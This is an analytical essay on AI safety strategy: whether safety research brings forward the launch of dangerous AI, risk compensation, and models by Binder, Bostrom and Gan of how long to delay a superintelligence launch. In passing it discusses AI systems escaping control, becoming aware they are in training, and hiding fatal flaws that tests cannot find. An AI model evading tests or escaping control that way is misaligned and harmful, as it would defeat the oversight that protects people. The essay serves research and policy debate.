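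Nobody could profitably sell a cleaning robot that occasionally killed a baby. Basic safety work removes faults like that, and then companies sell the robot. But if the catastrophic danger appears in a jump, when systems suddenly gain some skill such as recognising that they are in training, the early work will have removed the faults that were holding companies back without reducing that danger. The essay also describes two mechanisms that don't need a jump. Safety work can bring the risk down to a level that a company will accept but is much too high for humanity, because the company doesn't count all the future lives that extinction would prevent. And a record without accidents may lead companies to underestimate the danger to themselves.

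The writer concludes that much depends on whether safety is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. If it is all-or-nothing and hard to achieve, partial work probably won't make a powerful system safe but may lead someone to launch it. If safety failures vary in degree, any safety research reduces the harm.

The essay's summary of best and worst cases is unclear about whether safety is binary or graded. In the best case for research on present-day systems, the problem is fairly easy, today's methods carry over to powerful AI, the research doesn't make systems more capable, and safety is all-or-nothing. But the essay then says such research would still do some good even if it sped up deployment, because failure is continuous, which contradicts the all-or-nothing assumption. The writer may mean that safety has a threshold nearly within reach, so extra work could be decisive. An earlier passage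 about a "touch and go" situation supports that reading. The writer may instead mean that risk is graded, so all work helps a little. The first reading supports funding this research only when success is close, while the second supports funding it at any time.

The worst case is clearer. In it, alignment is very hard, the people in charge don't realise it, safety is all-or-nothing, and solving the problem requires new insights into agency and decision-making. Even then, the writer's "best case" is that the research replaces work companies would have done anyway, which frees their money for capabilities. Companies have little incentive to do theoretical research, so it adds more to the total than other safety research does. But it would also do more harm if it happened to supply the missing step that made nearly dangerous systems profitable, since nobody else would have supplied that step.

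Splitting the risk into two factors helps to separate these cases:

total risk = chance of a launch × risk if launched

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance of a launch and, with the stock of safety work at 100, a 50 percent risk if it happens. The total risk is 30 percent. On the graded curve, 10 more units lower the risk from a launch to 46.7 percent, but if they also raise the chance of a launch to 70 percent, the total rises to 32.7 percent. So even when safety is continuous, more work doesn't always help, and in this example it helps only if the chance of a launch stays below about 64 percent. With a known threshold of 150, the risk from a launch stays at 100 percent, so the same change in the chance of a launch raises the total from 60 to 70 percent. With a threshold of 105, the 10 units bring the total to zero however likely the launch becomes.

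These totals favor the argument against safety work because they count not launching as permanently safe, when the alternative to launching now is usually a later launch, perhaps by someone less careful. They still support the advice in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that safety researchers should report their work's effects on general capabilities alongside their safety results, so that others can see whether total risk went down.

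### Problems that leaders can see

A newer version of the argument concerns which safety problems people work on. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to delay a launch until researchers solve it, and illegible if they would launch without noticing it. He argues that solving legible problems brings the launch forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. On this view, making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

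Suppose the legible problems need 100 units of work and the illegible ones need 60. Researchers do 10 units a year on the legible problems and 5 on the illegible ones. Leaders launch in year 10, when the legible problems are solved but only 50 units of work have been done on the illegible ones, and the result is a catastrophe. Extra money that raises work on the legible problems to 12.5 units a year brings the launch forward to year 8, when only 40 units have been done on the illegible ones. If the money instead raises work on the illegible problems to 7.5 units a year, 75 units are done by year 10 and the launch is safe. If there is no extra money but someone persuades the leaders that the illegible problems are real, they wait until year 12, when those problems are solved too, and the launch is also safe.

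The same effect appears on a graded curve. If the risk halves with every 50 units of illegible work, the original plan carries a 50 percent risk, speeding up the legible work raises it to 57 percent, and speeding up the illegible work lowers it to 35 percent. Dai's argument therefore depends on leaders applying a threshold of their own and watching only part of the problem, not on safety being all-or-nothing.

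Commenters attacked that assumption first. One doubted that leaders would halt development over a known problem, since the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself MechaHitler. If leaders will launch anyway, solving a legible problem makes the launch safer without changing its date. This is the strongest reply, but later events have weakened it. Anthropic has put off training its next model, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support for Amodei's call to slow down. Voicing support falls far short of stopping, but Dai's argument requires leaders to respond to safety problems, and they now at least claim to.

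Other replies accept the assumption. Paul Christiano's defence of reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Dai restates it, is that researchers sometimes need to solve a legible problem to work on an illegible one. Another commenter pointed out that legibility comes in degrees, so trying to solve a half-understood problem may be the best way to make others understand it. A third commenter thought developers could leave many of the philosophical problems Dai has in mind until after they have built powerful AI, provided people could still correct it. There was also a general suspicion of any argument that people should do less of something good because others will respond badly. Dai answered that defenders of capabilities research could say the same, since everyone wants AI to be both capable and safe eventually.

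Dai's argument seems to be a sound guide to choosing between two safety projects, but a weak reason to avoid safety work altogether. In the numerical example, moving money to the neglected problems is clearly better. Cutting work on the legible problems would also delay the launch, but only if leaders would wait for that work to be finished.

### Whether safety only postpones the fall

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, extend the worry to safety measures in general. In their example, a rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is 4 feet above the ground. Giving it to her is wrong, because it will help her climb higher and the fall will be worse. They argue that AI safety is like the chalk if three things are true: an AI will eventually cause a disaster; the disaster will be worse the more powerful the AI is when it happens; and safety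 measures make the AI more powerful by the time of the first disaster. They define a disaster as one directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

Whether disaster is certain depends on the kind of risk. If every launch carries an independent 5 percent risk, the chance of getting through a hundred launches is 0.6 percent, so it is fair to call disaster certain. If the risk is instead a single 5 percent chance that the method used for every launch is flawed, there is a 95 percent chance that no disaster ever happens, and the climber may reach the top. The argument is therefore strongest against safety work that lowers a recurring risk without removing it.

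A recurring risk doesn't make disaster certain if it falls fast enough. If the first launch carries a 5 percent risk and every later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total over an unlimited series is just under 10 percent. Cappelen and colleagues reject the hope that risk will fall this way. They argue that safety depends on fallible people, rules and off-switches, and that near-perfection gets harder to achieve, like hitting an ever smaller bullseye, while causing damage takes no precision. They add that even if safety and danger were evenly matched, a chance lapse at a high level of power would be disastrous. These are good reasons to doubt that the risk will halve each time, but they rest on analogies and don't establish how fast the risk will fall, so they don't show that disaster is certain.

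Their premise that safety measures make the first disaster worse also leaves out the number of disasters. They raise this objection themselves, using the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though this makes the first attack fifteen times larger. They reply that the later disasters are less certain with AI, and that destroying the village might frighten the town into protecting itself. Much of their case therefore depends on small disasters making people more careful, and they offer no evidence about how often that happens.

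### Safer systems and lower standards

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when protection improves. It can happen with AI because whoever decides to launch may accept more danger than humanity should. In a simple model of when to launch a superintelligence, people weigh the safety gained by waiting against other threats, as McAleese does. A government that fears nuclear war accepts a riskier launch because war threatens its own survival more than humanity's. In this model, spreading a safety technique may sometimes raise total risk, because it can make a launch safe enough for such a government to accept while the danger is still too high for everyone else.

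A safety technique that brings a launch forward does harm only if something might otherwise have stopped the actor before it launched. Suppose a launch now carries a 12 percent risk, ordinary progress lowers that risk by one percentage point a year, and a selfish actor will launch once the risk falls to 10 percent. A new technique cuts the risk by 3 percentage points, so the actor launches today at 9 percent. Without the technique, the actor would have waited two years and launched at 10 percent, which is worse. But if an international agreement might have arrived during those two years and held everyone to a 1 percent risk, the technique raises the expected risk once the chance of that agreement exceeds about 11 percent.

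Risk compensation requires a risk that people can trade in small amounts. If everyone knew the safety threshold A, a selfish actor, like the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race, would have no reason to launch below it, and safety work could only make launching safe sooner. When the threshold is unknown, the actor can instead trade away some confidence that it has been met. A technique that raises this confidence from 88 to 91 percent changes the outcome in 3 percent of possible worlds and makes a launch more likely in all the others.

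Developers might also keep the extra safety instead of trading it away. In the race model of *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. When safety reduces performance only slightly, they keep safety high even if their rivals are close behind. When safety reduces performance a lot, which the paper describes as probably the more likely case, close competition leads them to cut corners on safety. This objection therefore applies less to a technique that makes systems safer without reducing performance than to one that developers can trade for speed.

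Rivalry may also matter more to developers than the level of danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which unsafe choices gave participants faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but a larger chance of a setback if they won or tied the race. The researchers varied the maximum risk across three versions to test whether people respond to the danger or to their position in the race. According to the title, falling behind drove the unsafe choices. If the same is true of companies, making AI safer would tempt them less than the compensation argument implies, because danger was not holding them back. But participants risked only a private setback, so the game is a poor model of a catastrophe that would also harm everyone else.

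Common standards would limit the harm from the least careful actor. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, find that AI companies' published capability thresholds differ substantially, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a company has crossed one. They propose common thresholds based on expected harm for the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biology, and on the observed rate of AI progress for automated AI research. If every company had to meet the same limit on risk, a safety technique could let a company launch sooner but could not make an unacceptable launch attractive to the least careful company.

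Fudenberg and Koh give the most detailed reply, in a model that combines a threshold with a graded risk. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The hazard of a disaster is zero as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. It may jump when that firm passes the threshold, and it never falls as the firm moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

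Faster safety progress makes restraint easier in this model. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ, and the firms' profits grow at rate a when both race at top speed. Firms that start level with the threshold do better by both keeping pace with it than by both racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g) × a

because racing gains them only the extra growth beyond what the rising threshold already allows. If a is 0.5 a year and g is 0.2, the hazard must be at least 0.4 a year before restraint pays. If g rises to 0.6, a hazard of 0.2 is enough. Fudenberg and Koh also show that faster safety progress widens the range of conditions in which restraint is an equilibrium and narrows the range in which racing is one. The firms do respond to better safety by moving faster, as the compensation argument predicts, but they move along the threshold, where there is no danger.

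Racing remains an equilibrium when the hazard is low enough, however fast safety progresses. Restraint is also harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. And restraint is reliably safe only if both firms know where the threshold is. Suppose they overestimate it slightly and advance in step with their estimate, at a hazard of 0.02 a year. Over 20 years the cumulative hazard is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 33 percent, although neither firm ever appears to race.

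## How long to delay a single launch

The harm from not knowing where a safety threshold lies is easiest to see without rivals. Suppose one body decides when to launch a single superintelligence, nobody else can launch first, and all the danger from AI comes at launch. The last assumption leaves out the danger from systems that developers already have, which Gan counts against a pause. The body then only has to choose how many years to wait.

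### When people can see whether alignment is solved

If safety is binary and anyone can check whether alignment is solved, launching an unsolved system means certain catastrophe. Even a small chance of reaching the solution is better than none, so waiting is better however long it takes, unless a war or a pandemic is sure to end humanity first. Once alignment is solved, people should launch at once.

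The advice to wait can still hold when an unsolved system is not certain to be catastrophic and a solved one is not perfectly safe. Suppose an unsolved system has a 90 percent chance of ending humanity, a solved one has a 10 percent chance, and other threats have a 0.1 percent chance each year. Waiting for the solution is then safer than launching immediately unless the solution is more than about 2,200 years away. If other threats were ten times as dangerous, the limit would be about 220 years.

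People who can recognise the solution don't need to know in advance how much work it takes. With the earlier bell curve for the required amount (median 100 units, σ = 1) and a field that has 100 units and adds 10 a year, there is a 50 percent chance that the problem is already solved and the launch goes ahead at once. Otherwise people keep working until they see that they have solved it. The wait averages about nine years, counting the cases with no wait, and has a one-in-ten chance of lasting more than 26. At a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has about a 99 percent chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.

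### When only a credence remains

If nobody can see whether alignment is solved, people have only a credence, or degree of belief, that it is. This credence rises as alignment work accumulates, so deciding when to launch is the same problem as when safety is graded, and people need a rule for when to stop waiting.

Damon Binder worked out such a rule in 2021. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises it as a trade between the background risk that builds up during a wait and the one-off risk of the launch. Let δ be the background risk of extinction per year, and R(t) the risk of a launch in year t. Assume that a successful launch removes the background risk. Humanity must survive until the launch and then survive the launch itself, so

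chance of success = e^(−δt) × (1 − R(t))

Differentiating this with respect to t shows that waiting raises the chance of success as long as

−R′(t) > δ × (1 − R(t))

The left side is how fast the launch risk is falling. The right side is the background risk multiplied by the chance that the launch would have succeeded, because an asteroid makes humanity no worse off if the launch was going to fail anyway. McAleese's rule, which compares the two yearly risks directly, leaves out the chance of success. The omission hardly matters when the launch risk is low, but at a launch risk of 90 percent the rule overstates the harm of waiting tenfold.

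If safety work removes a constant share, r, of the remaining launch risk each year, the left side is r × R. Setting the two sides equal gives the risk at which people should stop waiting:

R* = δ/(r + δ)

If launch risk falls 10 percent a year and the background risk is 0.1 percent, R* is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent. Launch risk reaches that level after about 39 years if it starts at 50 percent, and after about 23 years if it starts at 10 percent.

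The acceptable launch risk depends only on the ratio of r to δ. It would be about 9 percent if either the background risk were 1 percent a year or safety work removed only 1 percent of the risk each year. The risk compensation described earlier comes from actors whose own δ is larger than humanity's. If safety work achieves nothing, r is zero and people should launch however dangerous the system is. That conclusion assumes that the background risk stays constant forever, which makes extinction certain in the end. The conclusion would not follow if people could lower the background risk in other ways.

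The formula for R* applies only if the launch risk falls by a constant share each year. In McAleese's straight-line model, the risk instead falls by one percentage point every year. This always outweighs a background risk of 0.1 percent, so people should wait until the launch risk reaches zero.

The condition for waiting also compares only this year with the next. With the soft step, if people know that the solution is five years away, next year's work doesn't lower the risk at all. Someone who checked only one year ahead would therefore launch at a 90 percent risk. Waiting the full five years would raise the chance of success from 10 percent to almost 90.

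Under Binder's condition, with the same bell curve and field as before, people who cannot recognise the solution and can only track their credence should wait about 57 years and launch at a risk of about 3 percent. Their overall chance of success is about 92 percent, compared with 99 percent for people who can recognise the solution, and they wait about six times as long on average. Much of that extra waiting happens in worlds where alignment was already solved at the start.

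### Counting only the people now alive

Binder's calculation treats the survival of humanity as the only goal. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom instead asks what would be best for the people now alive, leaving out future generations. Philosophers call this standpoint person-affecting. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone alive today will die fairly soon without a radical advance in medicine.

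He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

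which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The bound depends heavily on the size of the prize. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the bound would be 33 percent.

He then lets people choose the date. Each person faces a death rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one, while safety work lowers the launch risk by a constant share each year. Expected remaining years of life are

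(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − R(t))/m₁

The first term counts the years people live before the launch, and the second the years they can expect after it. The best date is when the launch risk reaches

R* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

This is almost the same as Binder's formula, but it uses the yearly chance that an individual dies of any cause, 2.5 percent, instead of the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct. This change explains most of the difference in the recommended delays. The delays in the table below come from Bostrom's basic model with no discounting of future years, except in the last column, which uses Binder's formula with a background risk of 0.1 percent.

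| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk accepted at launch (Bostrom) | Best delay from 20% risk | Best delay from 50% risk | Best delay from 95% risk | Risk accepted at launch (Binder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | Any |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years | 9% |
| 10% | 19% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 1% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 0.1% |
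| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 0.04% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 0.02% |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who recalculated it found the error, and his formula does give 31.4.)

In the column that starts from a 50 percent risk, the delay is longest, at just under ten years, when safety progress is moderate and removes 7 or 8 percent of the risk a year. In each year of waiting, 2.5 percent of people die. When progress is slow, the reduction in risk does not make up for those deaths, so it is better to launch while most people are still alive to benefit. When progress is very fast, the risk soon falls to a level worth accepting. Waiting for decades is justified only when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow.

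Changing the model's assumptions changes the best delay but not the overall pattern. With a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. Discounting future years by 3 percent a year lengthens it to 11.3 years, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay shortens to 6.7 years. If people also value an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries, it lengthens to 8.4 years, with a risk at launch of about 21 percent.

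A known safety threshold could justify a long delay even if only people alive today count. If launching now carried a 90 percent risk, and people knew that a solution 20 years away would cut it to 10 percent, launching now would give people alive today an average of 140 more years of life, while waiting would give them about 780. Bostrom arrives at short delays both because he counts only people alive today and because he assumes that risk falls smoothly and ever more slowly.

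### The pause after AGI exists

Safety research may not progress at a steady pace, so Bostrom's next model divides it into phases. In Phase 1, before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Phase 2 begins when developers have AGI but have not yet deployed it widely. Researchers can then test the actual system and use it in their work, so he expects rapid progress that slows as they solve the easier problems. In his main example, risk falls at 70 percent a year for about the first four months of Phase 2 (2a), 25 percent a year for the next year (2b), 5 percent a year for the next five years (2c) and 2 percent a year indefinitely after that (2d).

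If AGI already exists and the risk is 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, exactly the length of the two fast phases. The earlier formula for R* shows why, although Bostrom calculated these pauses with discounting and his other adjustments. The risk falls from 50 percent to about 35 percent in the first phase, which lasts about four months, and to 26 percent by the end of the second, a year later. After that it falls by only 5 percent a year. At that pace a risk of up to about 32 percent is worth accepting, and 26 percent is below that, so people should launch. The best pause is 3.6 months with a starting risk of 5 percent and 6.3 years with a starting risk of 80 percent or more, and both also end when a phase ends.

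If people could also hurry through Phase 1, they often should. Suppose AGI is five years away by default, safety work would remove 5 percent of the risk in each of those years, and the risk today is 20 percent. Bostrom finds it best to get AGI immediately and launch 1.3 years later, instead of launching almost six years from now. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the risk today is 80 percent, it is best to take the full five years to reach AGI and then pause for another 2.2.

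The case for hurrying, unlike the case for a pause at the end, assumes that the burst of progress would be just as large without the years of preparation before it. Much of what researchers could do with a newly built AGI, such as testing it for hidden objectives, would use methods they had developed on earlier systems. If five years of preparation made the first months of Phase 2 more productive, hurrying would lose some of that benefit.

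The best pause also depends on the death rate during the wait. If weaker AI systems doubled that rate, for instance by making it easier to build biological weapons, the best pause for a 20 percent risk would shrink from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. If medical progress without AGI instead cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year, the best pause for a 95 percent risk would grow from 6.3 years to almost 25 years, or to about 41 years if the discount rate were also 1.5 percent instead of 3 percent.

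Bostrom cautions that real pauses might work less well than this. A pause might come too early, push development into secret or military projects, or let computing power pile up so that progress is explosive when it resumes. He finds it more attractive for a leading developer to use its own lead to take precautions, because such a pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months, shorter than the 1.3 years in his main example.

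### Launching on the results of tests

Tests let people decide when to launch as they learn about the risk, instead of fixing a date in advance. In the last of Bostrom's models, nobody knows how dangerous the AGI is when it first exists. The initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety work then lowers the risk, and researchers run a test each time it has fallen by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk at that moment.

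The average risk starts at 50 percent and falls to 40 percent by the first test. A pass lowers people's estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. Bostrom points out that tests like these separate terrible systems from passable ones but usually can't tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

Bostrom compares the best policy that uses the tests with the best fixed pause for people who start out equally uncertain. With the phases described above and AGI already in existence, the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.05 and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If progress in phase 2c is 10 percent a year instead of 5, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. The tests leave people better off in both cases, because the launch comes early mainly when the system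 is fairly safe. The gains are small, at most about 3.6 percent of the value people are trying to maximise, but he assumed infrequent and rather insensitive tests.

These tests give more information than a credence alone but less than seeing the solution. If the only possible risks were 0 and 100 percent, one such test would show which was correct.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, calls the accelerationist position he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. He objects that Bostrom counts only people now alive and mostly only their well-being, not what they want. He doubts that an average person, offered a life of 1,000 years, would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority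 of the world's population, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. Finally, he accuses Bostrom of making a case for haste in a way that lets him tell any critics he was only exploring one standpoint.

Bostrom answered similar criticisms in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting standpoint as the whole truth, but that it may be one part of a sound ethical view and it is reasonable to study the parts separately. When the researcher Jan Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. On preferences, he replied that many people want both their parents and their grandchildren to live longer, and that these wishes conflict. That reply doesn't address people who are not yet born, whom Häggström says he also cares about.

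Oliver Habryka, another participant, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on some remote chance of immortality. Bostrom responded that governments act much more as if they served present citizens than all possible future people. Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations, but said this is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. The evidence on what people want is mixed. One commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the plainest way, did not find extinction uniquely bad.

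Another reader showed how much depends on Habryka's distinction. He kept Bostrom's basic model but supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the best delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. People still expect about 1,000 more years of life, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 percent to 6 percent. The best delay was at least four years in every case in Bostrom's table, and at least 28 years if people would give up half their life expectancy. Bostrom's advice to hurry gives future generations no weight, and giving them even a little weakens it greatly.

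Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of people who die. On the go/no-go calculation, killing 97 percent of humanity to give the other 3 percent very long lives would then be about as good as a 97 percent risk of killing everyone. Most people would find the first option monstrous, and the second looks worse to anyone who cares about the future, because it probably leaves no survivors to have descendants. Bostrom replied that the 97 percent figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when it would be acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop. This is a fair description of the calculation, which the paper presents as its simplest, but it also means that the figure alone is not a reason to launch.

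In the basic model, people should launch when the risk falls to a fixed level. Every year of safety work brings the risk closer to that level, so a recommended wait of three years becomes two a year later. In this model, the same critic was therefore wrong to suspect that each year's living population would also prefer to wait three years, so that the launch would never come. Bostrom does mention other ways people might postpone a launch forever, such as by habitually treating any immediate danger as much worse than a distant one.

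Other readers questioned how large the benefit of launching would be. One thought that only the very rich might receive the new medicine. If a tenth of the population lived for 1,400 years and everyone else for 40, the go/no-go bound would fall from 97 percent to 77 percent. Others suggested that medical research or cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, might save many of the same people without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a slower timetable, but he thought that cryonics faced formidable social obstacles and that progress on ageing had been slow so far.

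### Problems that trial and error cannot find

All these calculations assume that launch risk keeps falling while people wait. In a LessWrong debate about takeoff speeds (how quickly AI goes from roughly human to vastly greater abilities), one participant disputed this, arguing that extra time with weaker systems helps only if it reveals every fatal problem. He thought it would take a miracle for trial and error to reveal them all.

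His opponent replied that extra time is useful as long as it has some chance of catching the last fatal problem. Researchers could demonstrate dangers convincingly enough to persuade others to work on them, try out alignment methods on powerful systems, and use those systems to do alignment research. The first participant answered that demonstrations and trials reveal only visible problems. He also expected AI to become good at alignment research at about the same time as at AI research in general, by which time it would be improving itself too fast for the help to matter. The opponent pointed out that AI might first automate half of both kinds of work, and that a leading project could choose to put its systems' effort into alignment.

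The sceptic's argument applies only to trial and error, where he thought the value of time levels off. He thought more time would still help people develop mathematical tools for understanding what happens inside an AI system, and that these tools might reveal all the problems. He said that experiments with weak AI add little to this theoretical work, because other goal-directed systems already in the world provide nearly as good feedback.

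Suppose there is a 90 percent chance of a fatal problem that trial and error cannot find, and that without such a problem the launch risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. A year's delay then raises the chance of a safe launch by only half a percentage point, instead of the five points it would add if there were certainly no hidden problem. Binder's rule still gives a wait of about 39 years, because the possible hidden problem cuts the chance of success tenfold at every launch date. In Bostrom's basic model, the best wait grows from 9.4 years to about 12, because people have less reason to hurry towards a launch that will probably fail. But delay is worth much less, so it is harder to justify when it has political or economic drawbacks that neither model includes.

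Hidden problems do more damage to a policy based on tests. In Bostrom's model, tests detect a dangerous system in proportion to its true risk, so a system with a 95 percent risk nearly always fails. But if no test can reveal its fatal flaw, it passes every time, and each pass makes people more confident. Tests would then lead to an earlier launch in the cases where launching ends in catastrophe.

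Once trial and error can no longer lower the risk of a launch, only theory can. If that risk is 90 percent and theory removes a thousandth of what remains each year, launching at once is best in Bostrom's basic model, because almost everyone now alive would die before the odds improved much. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, Binder's rule is to wait almost 600 years, until the launch risk has fallen to 50 percent.

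## Slowing development when danger builds up along the way

Binder's and Bostrom's single-launch models put all the danger from AI at one moment, so waiting exposed people only to other threats. If systems already in use can also escape control, waiting brings an AI danger of its own, because people spend longer alongside those systems. Gan's model of a laboratory covers this case with its hazard rate,

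λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard of the model in use, k the step hazard of gaining capability and S the stock of safety knowledge.

### Why slowing down does not help by itself

Suppose a laboratory gains one level of capability a month, with a state hazard of 0.02 a month and a step hazard of 0.02 per level. Each level then adds 0.04 to the cumulative hazard. If the laboratory takes two months per level instead, the step hazard still adds 0.02, because it falls to 0.01 a month but lasts twice as long. The state hazard adds 0.04 over the two months, so the total for the level rises to 0.06.

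The same cancellation happens at every speed. A small gain in capability, dF, takes dF/speed months, and multiplying the hazard rate by that time gives

hazard from gaining dF = [h(F)/speed + k(F)] × e^(−S) × dF

The step term no longer depends on speed, which now appears only in the denominator of the state hazard term. Slowing down therefore helps only if the extra months raise S enough to outweigh the extra exposure.

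Gan gives an example in which safety research has no effect. A rule cuts capability research from 50 percent of a laboratory's compute to 7.7 percent, which lengthens development from 18 months to 30. The chance of catastrophe, which is 75 percent without the rule, rises by 5.4 percentage points.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the same accounting to technology as a whole. Faster development shortens the time spent at each level of technology, which reduces state risk. According to Goff's (2025) summary of their model, when there is only state risk and no safety policy, acceleration generally lowers long-run risk, although it may raise short-run risk and shorten civilisation's life expectancy. Step risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk, stays the same because bringing a risky experiment forward doesn't change its danger.

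That last result requires the monthly step hazard to be proportional to speed. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments, faster growth increases transition risk, according to a passage from the current version of their paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary. A more than proportional rise seems plausible for AI, since a company that trains models in quick succession has less time to notice what each one can do.

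If doubling the speed quadruples the monthly step hazard, for example, crossing a level at speed v adds h/v + k × v. With h at 1 and k at 4, in arbitrary units, full speed (v = 1) adds 5, half speed adds 4 and quarter speed adds 5 again. Half speed is safest, even though the calculation assumes that nobody learns anything in the extra time. If there is any state hazard, the safest speed is above zero, because a laboratory that stopped would be exposed to that hazard forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach the same conclusion for economic growth.

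Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. They expect growth to improve safety by speeding up protective technologies and making people rich enough to pay for more protection. In Gan's model, safety knowledge comes from months of research, so a slower laboratory has more of it at each level of capability. If safety instead came mainly from wealth and better technology, slowing everything down would delay the protection along with the danger. However, the earlier version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper considers all sectors accelerating together, and a slowdown confined to frontier AI would leave the rest of the economy free to grow.

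Gan also finds a case in which a pause lowers risk even though nobody learns anything during it. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory resumes with more of it and crosses the later, more dangerous levels faster. A 12-month pause at the start of his scenario adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while it lasts but avoids 0.201 afterwards, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The benefit disappears if the pause starts after month 12.8, because the model on hold is by then too dangerous. The benefit also depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. If catching up quickly is especially dangerous, the stored compute could make the pause harmful, a concern known as overhang.

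### What a month of delay buys

When safety research does work, a month's pause adds to S and so reduces all the hazard still to come. It also adds a month of state hazard from the current model. For a short pause,

cumulative hazard saved per month = m × (hazard still ahead) − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month and w is the current model's state hazard, after allowing for what people already know. This is Binder's trade-off with the danger of the current AI in place of asteroids and wars.

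Gan's numbers come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals published in August 2026. The group puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent on an 18-month path at full speed, and at about 40 percent under a regime of safety cases, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and it gives these numbers "for the sake of example".

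Gan treats the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, with ordinary safety research continuing and compute held constant. Working backwards, he finds that each month of research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. A year then adds 1.03 to S, which multiplies later hazard by 0.36 and cuts the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause itself adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, which corresponds to a probability of 40 percent.

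The fall from 75 to 40 percent is therefore an input and gives no evidence that a year's pause would work that well. If the AI Futures Project had guessed 60 percent instead of 40, the same method would estimate safety research to be less than half as productive. Gan's results depend on one group's judgments and on his assumptions about compute, research and knowledge.

At the start of the scenario, a one-month pause reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117. The reduction shrinks as the model on hold becomes more dangerous and less of the path remains to protect, and after month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good. If the pause also moves research compute into safety, learning is 2.16 times as fast and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7.

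The AI Futures Project instead recommends slowing down late in development, when going too fast is most dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. It objects to holding research compute at a constant share because most of the extra time would come at low capability levels.

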